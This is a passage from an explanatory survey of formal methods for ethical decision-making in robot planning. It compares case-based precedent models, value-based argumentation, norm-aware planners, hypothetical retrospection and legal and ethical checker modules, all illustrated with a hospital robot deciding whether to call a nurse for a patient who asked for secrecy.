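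A more cautious approach, the result model, does not depend on which factors the decision relied on. As Prakken defines it, a precedent forces the same outcome in a new situation only if that situation has at least all the factors that favoured the outcome and no additional factors against it. Neither case A nor case B forces a call for the new patient, because the new situation adds LATE to case A and SECRECY to case B. If a patient needs help, has not asked for secrecy and is not holding up a delivery, the robot must call a nurse, because staff called one even when there was a reason against it.

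This kind of reasoning requires each factor to always favour the same side, but some facts don't. Horty and Bench-Capon discuss an example, which they credit to Prakken, in which hot weather favours jogging and wet weather counts against it, but weather that is both hot and wet favours jogging. They solve this by treating "hot and wet" as a third factor. A patient's plea for secrecy may need the same treatment. It usually counts against calling a nurse, but it might count in favour if the patient seems confused after a blow to the head.

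Factors can also come in degrees. HYPO originally used dimensions, such as the number of outsiders who had learned a secret, and Prakken extends the result model to them. A precedent then forces an outcome if the new situation favours that outcome at least as strongly on every dimension. If staff once called a nurse even though this caused a 20-minute delay, the robot would have to call when the delay is 1 minute and everything else is the same. A precedent with a 1-minute delay would not force it to call when the delay is 20 minutes. *Hierarchical models of precedential constraint* (2026) combines dimensions with a hierarchy of factors like CATO's and illustrates the result with cases from prison law.

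Precedents that force a decision may be uncommon, even in a large case base. Prakken reports on a master's project by Joep Nouwens at Utrecht University, which concerned decisions by a Dutch licensing office about whether people are fit to drive. The office did not want machine learning, because it is not transparent. Nouwens had 15,843 past cases with 123 dimensions each, and used 80% of them as precedents and the rest as tests. Where the precedents allowed both outcomes or forced both, the program needed some other way to decide:

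| Method | Agreement with the actual decision |
|---|---|
| Copy the most similar case | 92% |
| Follow precedent, otherwise "fit" | 70% |
| Follow precedent, otherwise "unfit" | 64% |
| Follow precedent, otherwise copy the most similar case | 91% |

When precedent does not settle a test case, exactly one of the two fixed answers, "fit" and "unfit", is right. The 70% and 64% therefore imply that precedent settled only about a third of the test cases if its answers were always right, and somewhat more if they were sometimes wrong. With 123 dimensions, a new case will often be less favourable than a precedent on at least one of them. A hospital would have far fewer cases about patients who ask for secrecy, so precedent would probably leave many of its robot's decisions open.

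Adding precedential constraint did not make the program more accurate than copying the most similar case. In the cases the constraint settles, however, it can improve the justification, because the program can show that every difference from the precedent makes the decision easier to defend. Prakken also warns that accuracy is evidence of a model's legal correctness only if the system and the people apply the same knowledge and reason with it in the same way.

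### Cases that attack other cases

A robot in a corridor has to do something even when precedent leaves the choice open. In 2016, Kristijonas Čyras, Ken Satoh and Francesca Toni published a method that always produces an answer, which they called abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning. It turns each case into an argument and applies Dung's theory to the result. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) restates the method in a more general form. In its simplest form, it works roughly as follows:

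1. Choose a default outcome, and create a default argument for it that has no factors.
2. Set aside every case with a factor that is missing from the new situation.
3. Let a case attack another if it has a different outcome and is more specific, meaning that it has all the other's factors and at least one more. If several cases could make the same attack, only those closest to the target do so.
4. Accept every argument that nothing attacks. Then accept any argument that the accepted ones defend, by attacking all its attackers, and repeat until there are no more to add.
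5. If the default argument is among those accepted, give the default outcome. Otherwise, give the opposite one.

The default is "do not call". Cases A and B both apply to the new patient because the new situation contains all their factors. Both are more specific than the default and have a different outcome, so both attack it. Nothing attacks them, since the case base has no more specific case in which staff decided not to call. The method therefore accepts A and B and rejects the default, and the robot calls the nurse.

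The reason model allowed either decision on the same two cases because no precedent covers NEED against SECRECY and LATE together. In the argumentation model, a decision continues to apply as more factors appear, until a more specific case goes the other way. No precedent has both SECRECY and LATE, so in this model the robot calls.

The models can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a patient needs help, but there is no plea for secrecy and no risk of a late delivery. The argumentation model sets aside both past cases because each contains a factor that this patient's situation lacks. Only the default argument remains, so the robot does not call a nurse. This result is absurd, since staff called a nurse in two harder cases. It happens because the simple version of the model compares sets of factors without considering which side each factor favours.

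| Factors in the new situation | Reason model | Argumentation model, default "do not call" |
|---|---|---|
| NEED | Must call | Do not call |
| NEED, SECRECY | Must call | Call |
| NEED, SECRECY, LATE | May do either | Call |
| The same three, after staff decide one such case against calling because of SECRECY and LATE together | Must not call | Do not call |

Changing the default to "call" would fix the first row, but the robot would also call a nurse for anyone in the corridor to whom no factor applies. A better repair might be to change what counts as more specific. The 2023 technical report allows any partial order on situations (a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked), so a designer could try one that takes the direction of each factor into account. *Learning Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation*, by Paulino-Passos and Toni, instead uses decision trees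 to learn which cases are relevant. Either way, the default remains an ethical choice, because it determines whether someone must find a precedent before the robot interferes with a patient or before it leaves one alone.

The models also differ in the last row of the table. Once staff decide against calling in a case with all three factors, that case attacks both A and B, and the argumentation model reverses its earlier answer. Logicians call a system non-monotonic if it may withdraw a conclusion when it receives more information, and *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2021) studies this property. In the reason model, the new case adds a ranking and removes none, so it settles an open question without undoing anything that A or B required. *Hierarchical models of precedential constraint* likewise finds that adding precedents to its models never removes a constraint,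 though a contradictory precedent can leave a decision-maker constrained in both directions.

These differences affect what the robot can truthfully tell the patient. Suppose it uses the argumentation model, calls the nurse, and says, "Precedent requires it." Under the reason model, that is false, because the robot could have kept quiet without contradicting any earlier decision. It would be more accurate to say, "Staff have called a nurse for a patient in need despite a plea for secrecy in one case and a late delivery in another. They have not yet decided a case with both." The patient could then argue about whether the combination should make a difference.

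A program might try to settle the combination by giving each case a strength. *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning* (Gould and Toni, 2025) presents a version in which cases can support as well as attack one another, and the program learns the strength of each case and relationship from data. This could produce a definite answer for the new patient, but if nobody had decided such a case before, the answer would depend on how the program generalised from other situations, and it would still be wrong to say that precedent requires it.

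### Should an ethical precedent bind?

A more basic objection is that an earlier decision may have been wrong. Common-law courts follow the principle that similar cases should have similar verdicts, and a court's place in the hierarchy determines whether it may overrule a precedent. A nurse who once ignored a patient's plea for secrecy has no comparable authority over what is right. If that decision was a mistake, a robot that follows it will keep repeating it.

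Reasoning from cases in ethics is known as casuistry, and it has been influential in medical ethics. *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics* describes placing a new case in a series of similar ones and judging it by its similarities to and differences from a paradigm case. The paradigm guides the judgement much as a cited precedent does in HYPO, but its influence comes from people's confidence in the verdict rather than from the authority of whoever gave it. A paradigm for the robot might be a patient who has collapsed and cannot breathe. Hardly anyone would doubt that the robot should call for help, even if the patient had earlier asked it not to.

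*Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo, 2019) sets out the idea that particular cases prompt moral intuitions, and that people have defeasible reasons to believe these intuitions, meaning reasons that can give way to stronger ones. Paulo complains that most supporters of case-based moral reasoning do not explain clearly how they resolve inconsistencies between their judgements, and proposes a method for resolving them. In ethics, a conflict between case A and a new judgement can be a reason to reconsider case A. The reason model has no step for this, because it uses the earlier ranking as a fixed test of the new decision.

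A defender of binding precedents could reply that consistency is valuable even when some of the decisions are imperfect. Patients could predict what a robot would do with their secrets, and two patients in the same position would get the same treatment. For these reasons, a hospital might reasonably adopt a policy that its robots follow staff precedents. "Precedent requires it" would then be true under the policy, but it would justify the robot's choice only to the extent that the policy was good. It might not satisfy a patient who was harmed because the robot followed a bad precedent.

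*Defeasible Case-Based Reasoning in Ethics*, by Luca Redondi of Ruhr University Bochum, proposes a formal model for non-binding precedents. The university's research group on reasoning and rationality announced the paper on 10 July 2026, ahead of that September's COMMA 2026 conference on computational models of argument in Barcelona. Redondi has a background in ethics, and a 2025 extended abstract had already treated casuistry in bioethics as a dialogue game, similar to HYPO's exchange of citations and replies.

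According to the abstract of Redondi's paper, existing formal models of case-based reasoning focus on whether precedents strictly force a verdict, whereas ethical precedents "inform defeasible arguments rather than impose strict constraints". Redondi's model uses a sequent calculus, a system of formal rules for deriving conclusions from premises, to generate presumptive arguments from precedents. These arguments hold unless something defeats them. Formal argumentation then addresses tensions between them, and Dung-style criteria specify which ones a rational person should accept.

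The contrast with earlier work is accurate for the reason model but less so for HYPO and CATO. As Wyner and Bench-Capon point out, CATO uses precedents only to construct arguments, which its users may accept or reject. It has no formal way to determine which arguments to accept. The method from Čyras, Satoh and Toni has one, and its conclusions are defeasible too, but in its basic form only a more specific case with the opposite outcome can defeat a case. The abstract describes a combination of the two, in which precedents generate arguments that can fail and formal criteria determine which to accept. It presents this as a logical model and mentions no working program or trial with real ethical cases.

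An invented example shows how a defeasible approach might handle the corridor. Cases A and B would each supply an argument for calling the nurse, while the plea for secrecy and the late delivery might together supply one against. If the opposing arguments attack each other and there is nothing else to consider, the dispute resembles the first exchange in Dung's quarrel, which neither side wins. The precedents would then favour calling without settling the matter, and the robot would need a further reason to decide.

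If the framework also admitted arguments from outside the case base, that reason could be a fact about this patient, such as heavy bleeding, or an objection to a precedent. For example, staff might have learned that the patient in case A stopped reporting symptoms after the nurse arrived, because the robot had broken a confidence. This would not change which factors were present in case A, so the reason model would still rank NEED above SECRECY. But in a defeasible model, someone could use what staff learned to attack the argument from case A, and the robot could then cite that case only if it could answer the objection.

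If any objection is enough to defeat a precedent, a planner trying to finish its deliveries could find one whenever a precedent got in its way. A designer would have to specify which objections count and how strong they must be compared with the reasons behind the earlier decision.

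## How can ethical considerations be weighed against the task's goal?

Dung's theory gives exact rules for deciding which arguments are defeated when arguments attack each other. Most of the methods below add something to it, such as a ranking of values, so that a robot can choose when its task conflicts with an ethical consideration.

### Which arguments survive

A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. Dung defines the grounded extension as the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. If there are finitely many arguments, a program can find this set by starting with the empty set and repeatedly adding whatever the current set defends, as Čyras, Satoh and Toni do for cases.

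In Dung's mock quarrel, let *i*₁ be the first speaker's complaint about recognition, *a* the second speaker's reply, and *i*₂ the charge of terrorism. Arguments *i*₁ and *a* attack each other, and *i*₂ attacks *a*.

1. The empty set attacks nothing, so it can defend only an argument with no attackers. That is *i*₂.
2. *i*₂ attacks *a*, which is the only attacker of *i*₁. The set {*i*₂} therefore defends *i*₁ as well.
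3. The set {*i*₁, *i*₂} defends nothing new, so it is the grounded extension.

Without *i*₂, the two remaining arguments attack each other and the grounded extension is empty. Dung illustrates this with Richard Nixon, who was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker and presumably not one because he was a Republican. A cautious reasoner accepts neither argument. A bolder one can use preferred extensions, which are the largest sets that contain no internal attacks and defend all their members. The Nixon example has two preferred extensions, each containing one of the arguments.

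"Call a nurse" and "go straight on" attack each other, as the arguments about Nixon do. A person can suspend judgement about Nixon, but the robot can't do so in the corridor, because waiting also delays the medicine. It therefore needs a reason to treat one attack as stronger than the other.

### An argument for an action

A first step is to state what each action is supposed to achieve. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, give a standard form, or scheme, for arguments about what to do. It has five parts:

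| Part of the scheme | The argument for calling a nurse |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | A patient in the corridor seems to need help |
| Action | Call a nurse |
| New circumstances | A nurse is on the way, the patient's secret is out, and the delivery will be late |
| Goal | The patient gets help |
| Value | Safety |

A robot's goal is the part of the new circumstances that it acts to bring about, and the value is the reason for doing so. Atkinson and colleagues show why the difference matters with a traveller in Liverpool who plans to catch a train to London to see a friend before the friend leaves for Australia. If the traveller only needs to be in London, the alternative is to drive. If the goal is to see the friend, they could meet at Heathrow. If the value behind the trip is friendship, a telephone call and an apology might be enough. Similarly, a robot that has been told only to fetch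 a nurse will not consider staying with the patient, which might also keep the patient safe.

An argument in this form gives a reason to act until someone raises a challenge that it cannot meet. Atkinson and colleagues list 16 critical questions, each of which can produce an attack. Five of them are especially relevant to the corridor:

| Critical question | Possible attack on calling a nurse |
|---|---|
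| Are the circumstances as described? | The patient is only resting |
| Will the action have the stated result? | No nurse is free |
| Could another action promote the same value? | The robot could stay with the patient |
| Does the action have a side effect that harms another value? | It breaks a confidence |
| Does it rule out an action that would promote another value? | The robot could have delivered the medicine on time |

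The robot can find out whether a nurse is free, but it can't determine whether help matters more than secrecy by learning more about the corridor. Atkinson and colleagues similarly say that, given complete information, there is only one rational choice of beliefs, but people may rationally choose different goals and actions.

### Ranking the values

Value-based argumentation frameworks represent this disagreement within Dung's theory. Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* starts from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman's idea that an argument's strength depends on the social values it advances. Each argument therefore has a value, and each audience ranks the values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* explains that an attack fails if the audience prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacking argument's value. Dung's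 rules then apply only to the attacks that succeed.

The hospital robot might have three arguments:

- **Call** a nurse, because the patient seems to need help (safety).
- **Go on**, because the medicine is due (punctuality).
- **Tell no one**, because the patient asked (privacy).

"Call" and "Go on" attack each other, as do "Call" and "Tell no one". "Go on" and "Tell no one" are compatible because the robot can do both.

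| Ranking | Attacks that succeed | Accepted arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, then privacy, then punctuality | Call defeats Go on and Tell no one | Call | The robot calls a nurse |
| Punctuality, then safety, then privacy | Go on defeats Call, and Call defeats Tell no one | Go on, Tell no one | The robot drives past |

The facts, the arguments and the attacks are the same in both rows, so the ranking alone decides what the robot does. In the second row, "Call" would defeat "Tell no one", but "Go on" defeats "Call", so the privacy argument survives even though privacy comes last in the ranking. The robot could then tell the patient that it kept quiet out of respect for the patient's wishes, but that justification would be unfaithful, because the robot would have kept quiet even if the patient had asked for nothing.

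Ranking the values doesn't always determine which action to choose. Frolov's *On the Bench-Capon Value-Based Argumentation Framework* states that a framework with a fixed audience has exactly one preferred extension, which is non-empty, if no cycle of attacks consists of arguments with the same value. Adding the option of staying with the patient would create such a cycle, because staying and calling a nurse both serve safety and are incompatible. With safety ranked first, one preferred extension would contain Call and the other would contain staying and Tell no one. A person might choose to stay because it also protects the patient's secret, but the framework has no rule for using a lower-ranked value to break the tie.

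Values with different labels, such as punctuality and safety, can overlap. Punctuality matters in a hospital largely because patients need their medicine, so a late delivery may threaten safety too. Chorley, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Automating Argumentation for Deliberation in Cases of Conflict of Interest*, avoid this problem by recording whose value is at stake. Their program reasons about a well-known dilemma in which Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will die without it. The shops are shut, and the only insulin he can reach is in the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. The program considers four values, which are Hal's life, Hal's wealth, Carla's life and Carla's wealth.

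The program constructs arguments for and against each action. It starts with the argument for promoting the highest value and tests it with three critical questions. Chorley and colleagues consider five rankings of the values, from selfish to sacrificial. Under the selfish ranking, each person puts even their own wealth above the other's life, and Hal takes the insulin. If no argument for promoting a value survives, the program looks for the least damaging action, beginning with one that harms only the least important value. The hospital robot could use a similar rule, since each of its options harms something, but it would still need a ranking that compares the patient in the corridor with the patient on the ward.

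### Where does the ranking come from?

A designer could write the ranking, the hospital could set it as a policy, or a program could derive priorities from precedents such as case A, which puts NEED above SECRECY. With any of these methods, the robot starts with a finished ranking, but Atkinson and colleagues doubt that people usually have one when they start to deliberate. They cite the philosopher John Searle's view that people more often form a preference ranking through practical reasoning than begin with one. For example, someone may discover how much they care about privacy only by thinking about what would happen if a nurse came.

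They therefore criticise software agents that choose from a fixed list of plans using a fixed utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number. Unforeseen options and consequences can arise at any time, and people may revise their preferences in response. A value-based framework makes it easier to find the preference that produced a decision and argue about it. But the robot in the table applies its ranking just as mechanically as it would apply a utility function, and it cannot offer an argument to a patient who thinks the ranking is wrong.

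A ranking of single values also does not determine whether several weaker considerations can together outweigh a stronger one. The reason model leaves undecided whether NEED outweighs SECRECY and LATE together. A value-based framework tests each attack separately, so it settles the question even though no one has decided it. If safety ranks first, the attacks from privacy and punctuality both fail, as would any number of attacks from lower-ranked values.

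Luo, Liao and Gabbay address the same difficulty for whole plans in *Value-Based Practical Reasoning*. A plan may promote some values and harm others along the way, so a ranking of values must be converted into a ranking of plans. They observe that no method of doing this is ultimately "correct". They construct an argument for a plan from each value it promotes and an argument against it from each value it harms. When these arguments conflict, the one based on the higher-ranked value prevails.

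In their example, a robot is fetching medicine from a pharmacy. It ranks safety first, then its own good condition, then privacy:

| Route | Promotes | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Through a neighbour's garden | – | Privacy |
| By the path, then across the road away from the crosswalk | Privacy | Safety |
| By the path and the crosswalk, then through water | Privacy, safety | Good condition |

The robot takes the third route because the argument from safety defeats the argument about getting wet. This seems sensible if the water is a puddle. But the model records only whether a value gains or loses, not by how much, so the robot would make the same choice if the water were likely to destroy it and the crosswalk were only slightly safer. Luo and colleagues prove that their method always favours a plan that promotes the highest value at stake, and they present this as a sign of rationality. It is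 also a substantive ethical position, because the method will never give up a small gain in the top value to avoid a large loss in the others.

### Arguing about goals and norms

A planner can also treat its task as open to argument. In *Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues start with a STRIPS-style planning problem in which actions take time and the agent may have goals it cannot achieve together. They add norms, each with a trigger, an action it requires or forbids, and a deadline. The agent may break a norm if it can defend doing so.

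For each candidate plan, the method constructs a separate argumentation framework:

1. One argument says that the agent should carry out the plan.
2. Every achievable goal supplies an argument for achieving it, and every norm that the plan triggers supplies an argument for complying with it.
3. If the plan misses a goal or breaks a norm, the corresponding argument attacks the plan. These attacks always succeed.
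4. Arguments for conflicting goals or norms attack each other. If the agent prefers one of them, only the attack from the preferred one succeeds.
5. The plan is justified if at least one preferred extension contains the argument for it.

A missed goal or a broken norm counts against a plan unless the plan serves a conflicting goal or norm that matters at least as much.

In the worked example, an agent wants to join a strike, submit a report and earn a certificate. It can't both strike and go to the office to submit the report. Taking company funding obliges it to attend a meeting soon afterwards, and taking a theory test obliges it to attend an interview. Maternity leave prohibits it from going to the office and from attending the meeting. The agent prefers the interview to the meeting, and prefers submitting the report to staying away from the office.

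| Plan | Goals achieved | Norms broken | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report | None | No |
| 2 | Report, certificate | Attend the meeting | Yes |
| 3 | Report, certificate | Attend the meeting, stay away from the office | Yes |
| 4 | Strike, certificate | Attend the meeting | Yes |

Plan 1 breaks no norms, but it gives up the certificate. Nothing in the problem conflicts with earning it, so the agent has no defence for missing that goal. Shams and colleagues choose among the other three plans by comparing the goals achieved first and the norms broken second. The agent's stated preferences are too few to settle this comparison, so the method counts goals and norms instead. All three plans achieve two goals, but plan 3 breaks two norms while plans 2 and 4 break one each, so plans 2 and 4 are equally good.

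The agent can defend plan 4 in a dialogue. If someone asks why it didn't submit the report, it answers that it achieved the strike, which conflicts with submitting the report. If they ask why it missed the meeting, it answers that it attended the interview, which conflicts with the meeting. These answers show that the plan is defensible, because the agent had a reason for each goal it gave up, but they don't explain why it chose the strike over the report. If it had chosen plan 2, it could have defended missing the strike by answering that it submitted the report.

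The order of comparison matters in the corridor example. Suppose the robot has two goals, to deliver the medicine and to deliver it within 7 minutes, and a norm obliges it to call a nurse when it finds a patient in need. Calling a nurse would make the delivery late. If nobody has specified whether the norm or punctuality is more important, driving past the patient and calling a nurse are both justified plans. The robot then drives past because that plan achieves two goals instead of one, and this comparison doesn't count the broken norm. If the hospital ranks the norm above punctuality, driving past is no longer justified and the robot calls a nurse. The robot would therefore put its task first if the hospital forgot to state that preference.

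*Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2019) extends the earlier version with goals that must hold for a certain period. In its example, a software agent advising people after an earthquake has two goals: to keep a hospital running for several time steps and to set up a camp for survivors. One norm requires the agent to stop distributing water after it detects contamination, and another forbids it to stop within three time units of building a shelter. If it detects contamination just after building the shelter, it has to break one of these norms. A plan that orders its actions differently might comply with both, so it makes sense to compare whole plans before starting.

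Shams and colleagues prefer arguments to numerical utilities because people working with the agent may need to understand its choices. In their earlier paper, they left it to future work to test the explanations with people.

### Looking back from each outcome

The methods so far treat the result of an action as known, but the robot can see only that the patient *seems* to need help. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) handles uncertainty with a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which evaluates a choice by how it would look in hindsight under each possible outcome.

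Suppose someone can either take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If they toss and lose, they get nothing, but they can still defend the choice because they had a good chance of something far better than an apple. If they take the apple, their defence is weaker because they gave up that chance. The procedure therefore recommends the coin toss.

Kolker and colleagues turn each possible outcome into an argument: it was acceptable to perform this action, which led to these consequences with this probability. An outcome of one action attacks an outcome of another if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

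- Did the second outcome violate a moral principle that the first did not?
- Was the second action more likely to violate that principle?

An unlucky result is therefore not enough to condemn a choice. A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total good they do, asks whether the first outcome was better and whether the first action had the better expected outcome. The program looks for an action with no attacked outcomes. If there isn't one, it picks the action whose unattacked outcomes have the highest total probability.

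The program's demonstration uses an automated university library. A student is revising the night before a test, and the system detects that all the other students borrowed the same book. The example assumes that recommending the book raises the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%. But the recommendation uses the other students' data without their consent, and there is a 5% chance that they find out.

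| What the program takes into account | Choice |
|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | Recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, discovery costs 1 | Recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, discovery costs 5 | Ignore the book |
| Avoiding discovery matters immeasurably more than passing | Ignore the book |
| Passing is worth 1, and a rule forbids misusing data | Ignore the book |

The third result is very close. Recommending the book has an expected value of 0.54 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.29, against 0.30 for ignoring it. If the penalty for discovery were 4.7 instead of 5, the program would recommend the book. A reader could easily follow the program's arguments in either case, but would not learn from them that the decision depended on such a small difference in a guessed number.

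In the last row, recommending the book breaks the rule in every outcome, so that action scores 0. Ignoring it scores 0.3, because Kolker and colleagues count it as defensible only if the student passes anyway. The system therefore chooses an action with a 70% chance of being indefensible. They call this a moral dilemma, and the program usefully shows it as one instead of reporting that it found the best option.

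But the score measures how often an objection would arise, not how serious it would be. Suppose driving past the patient in the corridor carries a 10% chance of serious harm, while calling a nurse removes that risk but certainly breaks a confidence. If the program treats both harm and broken confidences as violations of principle, driving past scores 0.9 and calling a nurse scores 0, so the robot drives past. If a designer instead assigns a penalty of 100 to the harm and 1 to the broken confidence, the robot calls the nurse. The choice depends on whether the designer treats privacy as a rule or as a penalty, even though the arguments look similar.

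The library example shows that the program gives different answers under different ethical assumptions, and that people can trace those answers. The example does not test whether anyone finds them acceptable. Kolker and colleagues supplied the possible outcomes themselves and left generating them to future work. A planner built on the procedure appeared in 2025.

### What sums, orderings and arguments hide

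A weighted sum lets several small considerations outweigh a larger one. With the earlier weights of 3 for NEED and 2 each for SECRECY and LATE, driving past beats calling a nurse by 4 to 3. Under a strict ordering with safety first, calling a nurse wins because the lower values matter only when the options are equally safe.

| Method | What people can see | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | How much of one value the robot will give up for another, if it reports the weights | Why those rates are right, and which consideration was decisive if it reports only the total |
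| Strict ordering | Which value prevails in any conflict | How much the lower values lose for a small gain in the top one |
| Value-based arguments | Which objections came up and which value defeated them | Objections nobody entered, and the effect of several weak ones together |
| Goals and norms (Shams and colleagues) | What the plan gave up, and which conflict excuses it | Ties that the method settled by counting, and the precedence of goals over norms |
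| Hypothetical retrospection (Kolker and colleagues) | How defensible the choice would look if things went badly | How serious an objection is, and how close the numbers were |

The case for arguments over sums is weaker than it may look from this table, because systems that use arguments often use the other methods too. The value-based framework uses an ordering to decide which attacks succeed. The retrospection program uses expected values in its utilitarian version, and it can also put utilities into classes, where anything in a higher class outweighs everything below it. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge a problem with these classes. If a holiday is in a higher class than apples, the program would give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a minute chance of the holiday.

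Arguments make a decision easier to challenge than a weighted sum does. A patient told that "safety defeated privacy" can dispute that claim directly by replying that a nurse's visit would make them less safe, while a patient told that "4 beats 3" first has to ask what the numbers represent. A weighted sum with its parts listed would be easier to challenge, and it would show how close the decision was better than arguments would. There seems to be no good reason for a planner to report only the arguments or only the sum.

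### When the context changes the weighing

People rarely rank values the same way in every situation. A hospital might put privacy above punctuality on an ordinary day and reverse them during an emergency. *CAVA* (Contextual Argumentation for Value-based Assessment), by McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), proposes a way to represent such changes. It links each option to observable features, each feature to a value, and values to more abstract values. Preferences can apply at each level. A context is a set of conditions and the changes made to the model when they hold. These changes can add or remove facts, values or rankings.

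In one example, a garden sprinkler system has two values, keeping the garden watered and conserving water. Watering ranks first by default, so the system turns the sprinkler on. When it rains, the garden will be wet whether or not the sprinkler runs, and the ranking no longer applies. Both options then have an acceptable argument, but leaving the sprinkler off satisfies both values, so the system should leave it off.

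The second change, to the ranking, is necessary. If the model recorded the rain but kept the ranking, the argument for turning the sprinkler on to water the garden would still defeat the argument for saving water. By CAVA's rules, the two options would then tie, even though one wastes water. A fixed ranking can therefore cause a lower-ranked value to be ignored when the higher one is no longer at stake.

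Removing the ranking helps in the sprinkler case because one option is good in every respect, but the hospital robot has no such option. If an urgent delivery removed the ranking of safety over punctuality, there would be an acceptable argument for calling a nurse and another for driving past, but neither action would satisfy both values. The context would have to supply a new ranking, and someone would have to defend it.

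Contexts can also conflict. CAVA then applies the more specific one, which has all the other's conditions and at least one more. Suppose one context ranks privacy above safety when a patient asks for secrecy, and another ranks safety above privacy when a patient is bleeding. If a bleeding patient asks for secrecy, both contexts apply and neither is more specific, so McKinlay and colleagues' method does not define a combined model. A designer who used CAVA for the robot would have to find such combinations in advance and rewrite the contexts. McKinlay and colleagues have not yet implemented CAVA in software.

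## At what point in planning should ethical reasoning act?

Most methods for weighing values start from a short list of options, but a planner has to produce that list and may examine thousands of partial plans to do so. Ethical reasoning can act before the search, by removing or penalizing some actions. It can also act during the search, by influencing which partial plans the planner extends, or afterwards, by rejecting or ranking finished plans.

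| When it acts | Cost in computation | Justification it can give |
|---|---|---|
| Before search | Little more than ordinary planning | A rule forbids the alternative, or the alternative cost more |
| During search | Often high, because there are many partial plans to assess | Why the planner kept or dropped an option, if it saves a record |
| After search | Low for ranking a few plans, high for showing that no better plan exists | Why the chosen plan beats the others on the list |

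### Limits set before the search

*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) distinguishes local from global ethical evaluations, which helps show which principles can act this early. An evaluation is local if it considers only what the agent chose, and global if it must also consider what else the agent could have done. A rule against lying is local, so a designer can enforce it by removing lies from the available actions. "Do whatever has the best outcome" is global, because applying it requires comparing outcomes. *Bounded Morality* (2026) similarly represents deontology, which judges actions by rules or duties, as hard limits on what an agent may do, and act utilitarianism as a sum of value over the whole course of events.

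*Towards Legally and Ethically Correct Online HTN Planning for Data Transfer* (Hayashi and Satoh, 2022) adds norms to a planner that moves personal data between computers. Legal norms become preconditions of actions and ethical norms become costs, so the planner can never break the law but can depart from an ethical guideline, which raises the plan's cost. *Principles2Plan* also turns ethical rules into action costs, then passes the problem to Fast Downward, a standard planner, which treats these costs like any others.

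For the hospital robot, a designer could make "nobody here needs help" a precondition of driving straight on. The robot would then have to call a nurse or stay with the patient. But if the goal includes delivery within 7 minutes, neither option achieves it and the planner finds no plan. Using penalties instead avoids this problem. Suppose the goal is simply delivery, with a penalty of 1 for each minute, 10 for leaving NEED unanswered and 1 for overriding SECRECY. The total is then 16 for driving on, 9 for calling a nurse and 15 for staying, so the robot calls a nurse.

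Neither version gives much justification for its choice. A planner with the precondition never evaluates driving on, so it can cite the rule but can't compare the two options. A planner with costs can report that its chosen plan costs 9 and the other 16, but the totals alone explain little.

### Checkers that judge finished plans

Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner*, took the norms out of the planner and put them in two separate modules. Laws and ethical standards differ between countries and take expertise to write down, so it makes sense for specialists to maintain each module, possibly on its own server. The system works as follows:

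1. The planner breaks its task into smaller tasks and finds the cheapest plan.
2. A legal checker tests each action in the plan. If any action is illegal, it rejects the plan.
3. The planner produces the next cheapest plan, and continues until it has a set number of lawful plans or runs out.
4. An ethical checker ranks the lawful plans and returns the best one.
5. The planner starts to carry out that plan, and repeats the process if circumstances change.

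The test scenarios involve a company with seven computers, or nodes, some of them outside the EU. The planner has to collect a user's data, process it on node 4 to produce recommendations, and deliver the result to another node. Using a busy node costs 10 instead of 1. The legal checker applies EU data protection law, including whether the user has agreed to let each item leave the EU. The ethical checker uses six criteria, in this order:

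1. Technical safety of the nodes
2. Number of sensitive categories of data
3. Bias in the processing
4. Efficiency
5. Regulatory protection
6. Total amount of data

A criterion matters only if the plans tie on every criterion ranked above it. One available process uses two sensitive categories of data and has a bias level of 1, while another uses one category and has a bias level of 3. If these are the only choices and the routes are equally safe, the checker picks the more biased process because it uses fewer sensitive categories.

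In one scenario, the result had to reach node 5, which is in the EU, through either node 3 or node 7. Node 7 is outside the EU but had the higher safety level, so the checker chose it. When node 7's safety level dropped to low partway through, the system switched to node 3. In another scenario, after the plan had started, a user withdrew permission for one item to leave the EU, and the planner switched to a different set of data. The system could justify each change by naming the criterion or permission behind it.

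Hayashi and colleagues compared three ways for the modules to communicate, averaging the results over eight scenarios:

| Mode | How the checkers get facts | When the system checks again | Computing time | Exchanges between modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Ask the planner each time | After every action or observed change | 100% | 100% |
| All-subscription | Keep a copy of every fact | After almost every action, and after observed changes | About 100% | 0.37% |
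| Subscription | Keep a copy of the facts their norms depend on | After actions that change one of those facts, and after observed changes | 48% | 0.13% |

In the simplest scenario, there were 16,916 exchanges in the default mode, 84 with all-subscription and 25 with subscription. All the modules ran on one laptop, where an exchange takes almost no time, so the reduction would matter more on separate servers. The slowest scenario, in which a user withdrew permission twice, took 86 seconds in the default mode and 50 seconds with subscription, which is still a long time for a network of seven nodes.

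Subscription also depends on someone listing every fact that matters ethically. Suppose the hospital robot moves the patient's bed and visitors can then overhear the conversation. If nobody listed "visitors can overhear" as a relevant fact, moving the bed would not trigger a new check.

### When the best option never reaches the checker

The ethical checker picks the best of the plans it receives, but does not judge whether a plan is right or wrong. The planner selects those plans by cost. If the hospital robot's planner passed on only its lowest-cost plan, which is to drive straight on, the legal checker would probably find nothing illegal in it, and the ethical checker would have no other plan to compare it with.

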